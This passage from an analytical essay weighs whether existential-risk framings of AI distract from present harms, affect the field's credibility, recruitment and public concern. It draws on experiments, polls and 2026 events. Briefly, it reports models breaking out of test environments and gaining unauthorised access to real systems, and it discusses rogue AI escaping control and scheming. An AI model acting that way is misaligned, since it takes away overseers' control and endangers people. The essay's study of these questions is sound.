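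Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. Depending on the study, they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be.

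The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings. The p-value, adjusted for multiple tests, is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none.

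| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
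| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first effect is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it counts against the critics, because people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of immediate harm. The only sign of distraction, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, did not recur in the larger third study.

The participants read five headlines once, which may affect people much less than years of news coverage. They also did not have to choose between the dangers. Someone can rate both at 8 out of 10, but a funder with $10 million has to decide how much to give to each.

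Swoboda and colleagues examine institutions through argument instead of experiment. They take the charge to be that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

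They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, people worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, while people worried about extinction might think this ineffective. One author works for the Future of Life Institute and so has some stake in the answer. A bigger weakness is that the examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of danger, but not how much they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

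Neither paper shows whether research on extinction takes money from research on present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments do not answer questions about funding or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. To find out, we would need to know what each funder would otherwise have paid for. A donor who would have bought bed nets takes no money from research on biased algorithms, but a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research may have to cut one project to pay for another.

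The charge also gives little reason to drop any particular framing, because researchers who replaced "prevent deceptive alignment" with a clearer framing of the same catastrophe would still be talking about extinction.

### What outsiders think of the research

In 2023, according to Price, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about AI and extinction sounded more like religion than research. That December, members of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology made a more specific complaint in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose new AI Safety Institute was going to fund outside research. They called findings in AI safety "often self-referential" and said the findings lacked the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert critics. They also wrote that people in the field disagree significantly about its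 scope, categories and definitions (letter quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023).

The members wanted NIST to award the money transparently and to promote scientific quality among its research partners, and they asked for a briefing. Summerfield and colleagues later made a similar complaint about the small group that studies scheming. The members' complaint also suggests how a confused framing can harm work that does not use it. A politician who notices that researchers can't agree on their definitions may distrust the whole field, including people who test whether models can write malware.

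Researchers who find that a well-known argument is bad can keep defending it or publicly withdraw it. Garfinkel favoured openness when answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020. He thought admitting uncertainties and confusions might lead outsiders to take the field more seriously in the long run. He noted that prominent critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker were mostly responding to the classic arguments. If those arguments are weak and researchers keep defending them, critics can refute them and reasonably think they have answered the concern about AI risk.

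Suppose a minister thinks there is an even chance that AI safety is a careful field, and then learns that one of its best-known arguments is bad. If careful fields make such mistakes half as often as careless ones, her odds that the field is careful fall to 1 to 2 (33%). If careful fields withdraw a bad argument 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, seeing the researchers withdraw this one quadruples her odds to 2 to 1 (67%). If they keep defending it instead, her odds fall to 1 to 8 (11%).

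With these invented figures, the field ends up more credible after a withdrawal than it was before the mistake came out. But the minister trusts it more only because she thinks careless fields seldom withdraw anything. Someone who sees a withdrawal as just an admission of error would stay at 33%. Researchers who expect nobody else to find the mistake may also be tempted to keep quiet.

The withdrawal also has to be visible. When Garfinkel suggested that people had only recently noticed problems with the classic arguments, Wei Dai objected that he and others had been pointing them out online for years. Garfinkel agreed that good critiques had existed for more than a decade, but a politician who does not read specialist forums would have had no way of knowing about them.

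### A danger that people find hard to believe

An argument can also damage a field's credibility by sounding implausible, even if it is sound. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) believes this has happened with stories of AI escaping human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would make available, whether people or machines use it. A doomsday cult, for example, might use it to design a deadly virus. But many people find rogue AI implausible, so they mistakenly dismiss the whole danger.

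Nielsen gives no data for this, but Gowers partly fits the description. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to talk of an AI's goals. His argument doesn't work against the cult example, because the cult's members supply the wants.

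Opinion polls give less support to Nielsen's claim. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. At least 25% of Americans must therefore worry more about people than about autonomous AI without dismissing the threat to human survival. But Nielsen was mainly trying to explain why scientists and technologists disagree, and a poll of the public can't settle that.

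If Nielsen is right, people doubt the story of rogue AI and not just the word, so a more neutral name would not help. Researchers could talk about misuse first, as he does, but they could not honestly stop mentioning rogue AI while they still believed it was a risk. They would lose more trust if the public found out later. Nielsen does not deny that AI might escape control.

### When the reasons change

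*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Tom Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the case for working on AI changed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed that AI would probably improve in a sudden jump. This assumption explained how a single system could gain a decisive advantage and why people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued that misaligned AI could cause humans to lose control of the future even if progress was gradual. Other people worried about misuse, or about AI making war between great powers more likely, which are not alignment problems.

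Ngo made a similar list in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). Most of the items on it came from the early argument or built on it, although critics had since disputed parts of that argument. Some doubted that it mattered whether an AI would maximise expected utility, and others doubted the sudden jump.

A sceptic may see this as the "justification drift" Garfinkel warned about, but changing the reasons for a belief is not always a fault. Geologists who thought the continents had moved were right, even though early explanations of the movement failed.

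One way to tell the difference is to see whether people's estimates change. Garfinkel's did, falling tenfold to between 0.1% and 1% for this century. If someone's estimate stays at 20% after their main argument fails, the argument that replaced it may happen to be exactly as strong. More probably, the old argument was never the real reason for the estimate.

People's recommendations should change too. If AI improves gradually, developers have more chance to learn from small failures, and solving every problem in advance matters less. Garfinkel thought that more gradual progress makes political instability more important relative to alignment failures. Someone who no longer expects a sudden jump but still recommends the same research should explain why.

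How people found the new argument also matters. If a group rewards its members for finding reasons to worry and seldom looks for reasons not to, it will keep finding new arguments whether or not the danger is real. The fact that someone found a replacement argument is then weak evidence of danger.

Garfinkel described an intuition behind both the old and the new arguments: it would be bad to create AI systems that are more powerful than we are and have different goals, and it might be hard to make sure that their goals do not differ from ours in some subtle but important way. He expected to keep feeling that there was something to this even if the newer arguments also had major problems. Because he says so openly, other people can decide how much weight to give the intuition, even though his conclusion sounds fixed. Adamczewski wanted people who prioritize AI to be similarly clear about which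 arguments actually motivate them. That clarity would save critics from refuting arguments that nobody relies on, but it would not protect the intuition from the charge of confusion, because the intuition is also about an AI's goals.

### Who joins the field, and why

In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman was very worried about AI, particularly that it could kill everyone, and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. In early September, Tsimerman announced that he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term,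 but he thinks the field needs everyone it can get.

His case shows how hard it is to tell how much talent a framing draws away from other work. A critic might regret losing a great mathematician to a possibly confused problem, but one of the mathematician's two reasons for switching would still hold even if every framing of AI risk were confused.

Gowers agreed to join the institute's advisory panel before he had thought much about the danger. Part of him had resisted thinking about it because he feared the moral responsibilities he might have to face. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. Then, at a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety, gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Yudkowsky. He read it within 24 hours and found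 it better than he had expected. He had planned to write mainly about a paper in which Tsimerman and Andrew Critch try to classify the ways AI might kill us all, but he wrote mostly about the book.

A colleague recruited Gowers, and the book influenced which account of the danger he passed on to his readers. Vivid accounts spread more easily than classifications, so if the vivid account is confused, newcomers start with a confused idea of the problem. Mathematicians may still be good people to attract to a doubtful framing, because they know how to turn vague ideas into definitions. But they may prove theorems about a definition that misses the point, as Thorstad thinks happened with power-seeking.

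Newcomers may also join because of arguments that specialists have abandoned. In 2020 Garfinkel thought the classic arguments had become more prominent outside the core of the AI safety community than within it. They had little influence on most of the research but still affected career decisions. Introductory reading can continue to spread them. Garfinkel thought the popular book *The AI Does Not Hate You* might contain the cleanest version of the classic argument, which no longer convinced him. He preferred to recommend Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, partly because it covers several risks and depends less on any one scenario.

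People who design training courses face the same choice. Students who have learned to write testable definitions and design control conditions can use those skills under another framing, but those who have only learned to explain why AI systems will scheme may have to start again. Suppose a vivid framing attracts 50 recruits a year and a more careful one attracts 20. If the vivid framing turns out to be confused, it will still have supplied a larger number of useful people if more than 40% of its recruits can move to other problems.

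Strong beliefs about AI can also affect the advice that recruits receive. Lempel and colleagues say that the classic arguments motivated many career changes. Garfinkel recalled that, a few years before 2020, people in his part of the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) thought human-level AI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. They were unsure whether to encourage anyone to take a doctorate in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time the students graduated. That worry looks mistaken in hindsight, because a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2016 would have finished in 2021, just before the number of staff at AI safety organisations nearly tripled.

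Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience atypical. One person replied that the description mostly did not match their own impression, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. Another participant suggested looking for actual mistakes in career changes or funding decisions, and was not sure there were any. Garfinkel's recollection is therefore some evidence that strong beliefs affected how people thought about careers, but not that those beliefs led anyone to give up a doctorate.

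Nielsen worries more about what recruits do after they join. He argues that people who fear rogue AI go into alignment research, which makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the development of dangerous abilities. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race between developers. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. The example doesn't establish this, because companies had commercial reasons to make their chatbots polite and might have managed it without researchers who worried about extinction.

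### Concern without the technical terms

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

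Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. People can understand this warning without a definition of scheming. Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Ten days after the resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

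These reactions suggest that public concern may no longer depend on the technical framings. If so, researchers could stop using "instrumental convergence" without reducing that concern, and defenders could not justify keeping a doubtful framing by saying that it alerts people to the danger.

The evidence for this is indirect. A post can reach people who disagree with it, and neither poll asked why people were worried. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, so Coxon may have drawn attention to existing worries without adding to them. His warning about power and resources is also close to a plain-language version of instrumental convergence. The public may also be relying on experts such as Hubinger and Christiano, whose reasons may include the disputed framings. If those experts changed their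 minds, public concern might eventually fall too.

In the same poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Officials would need clear framings to write those standards, even if voters did not need them to support the idea.
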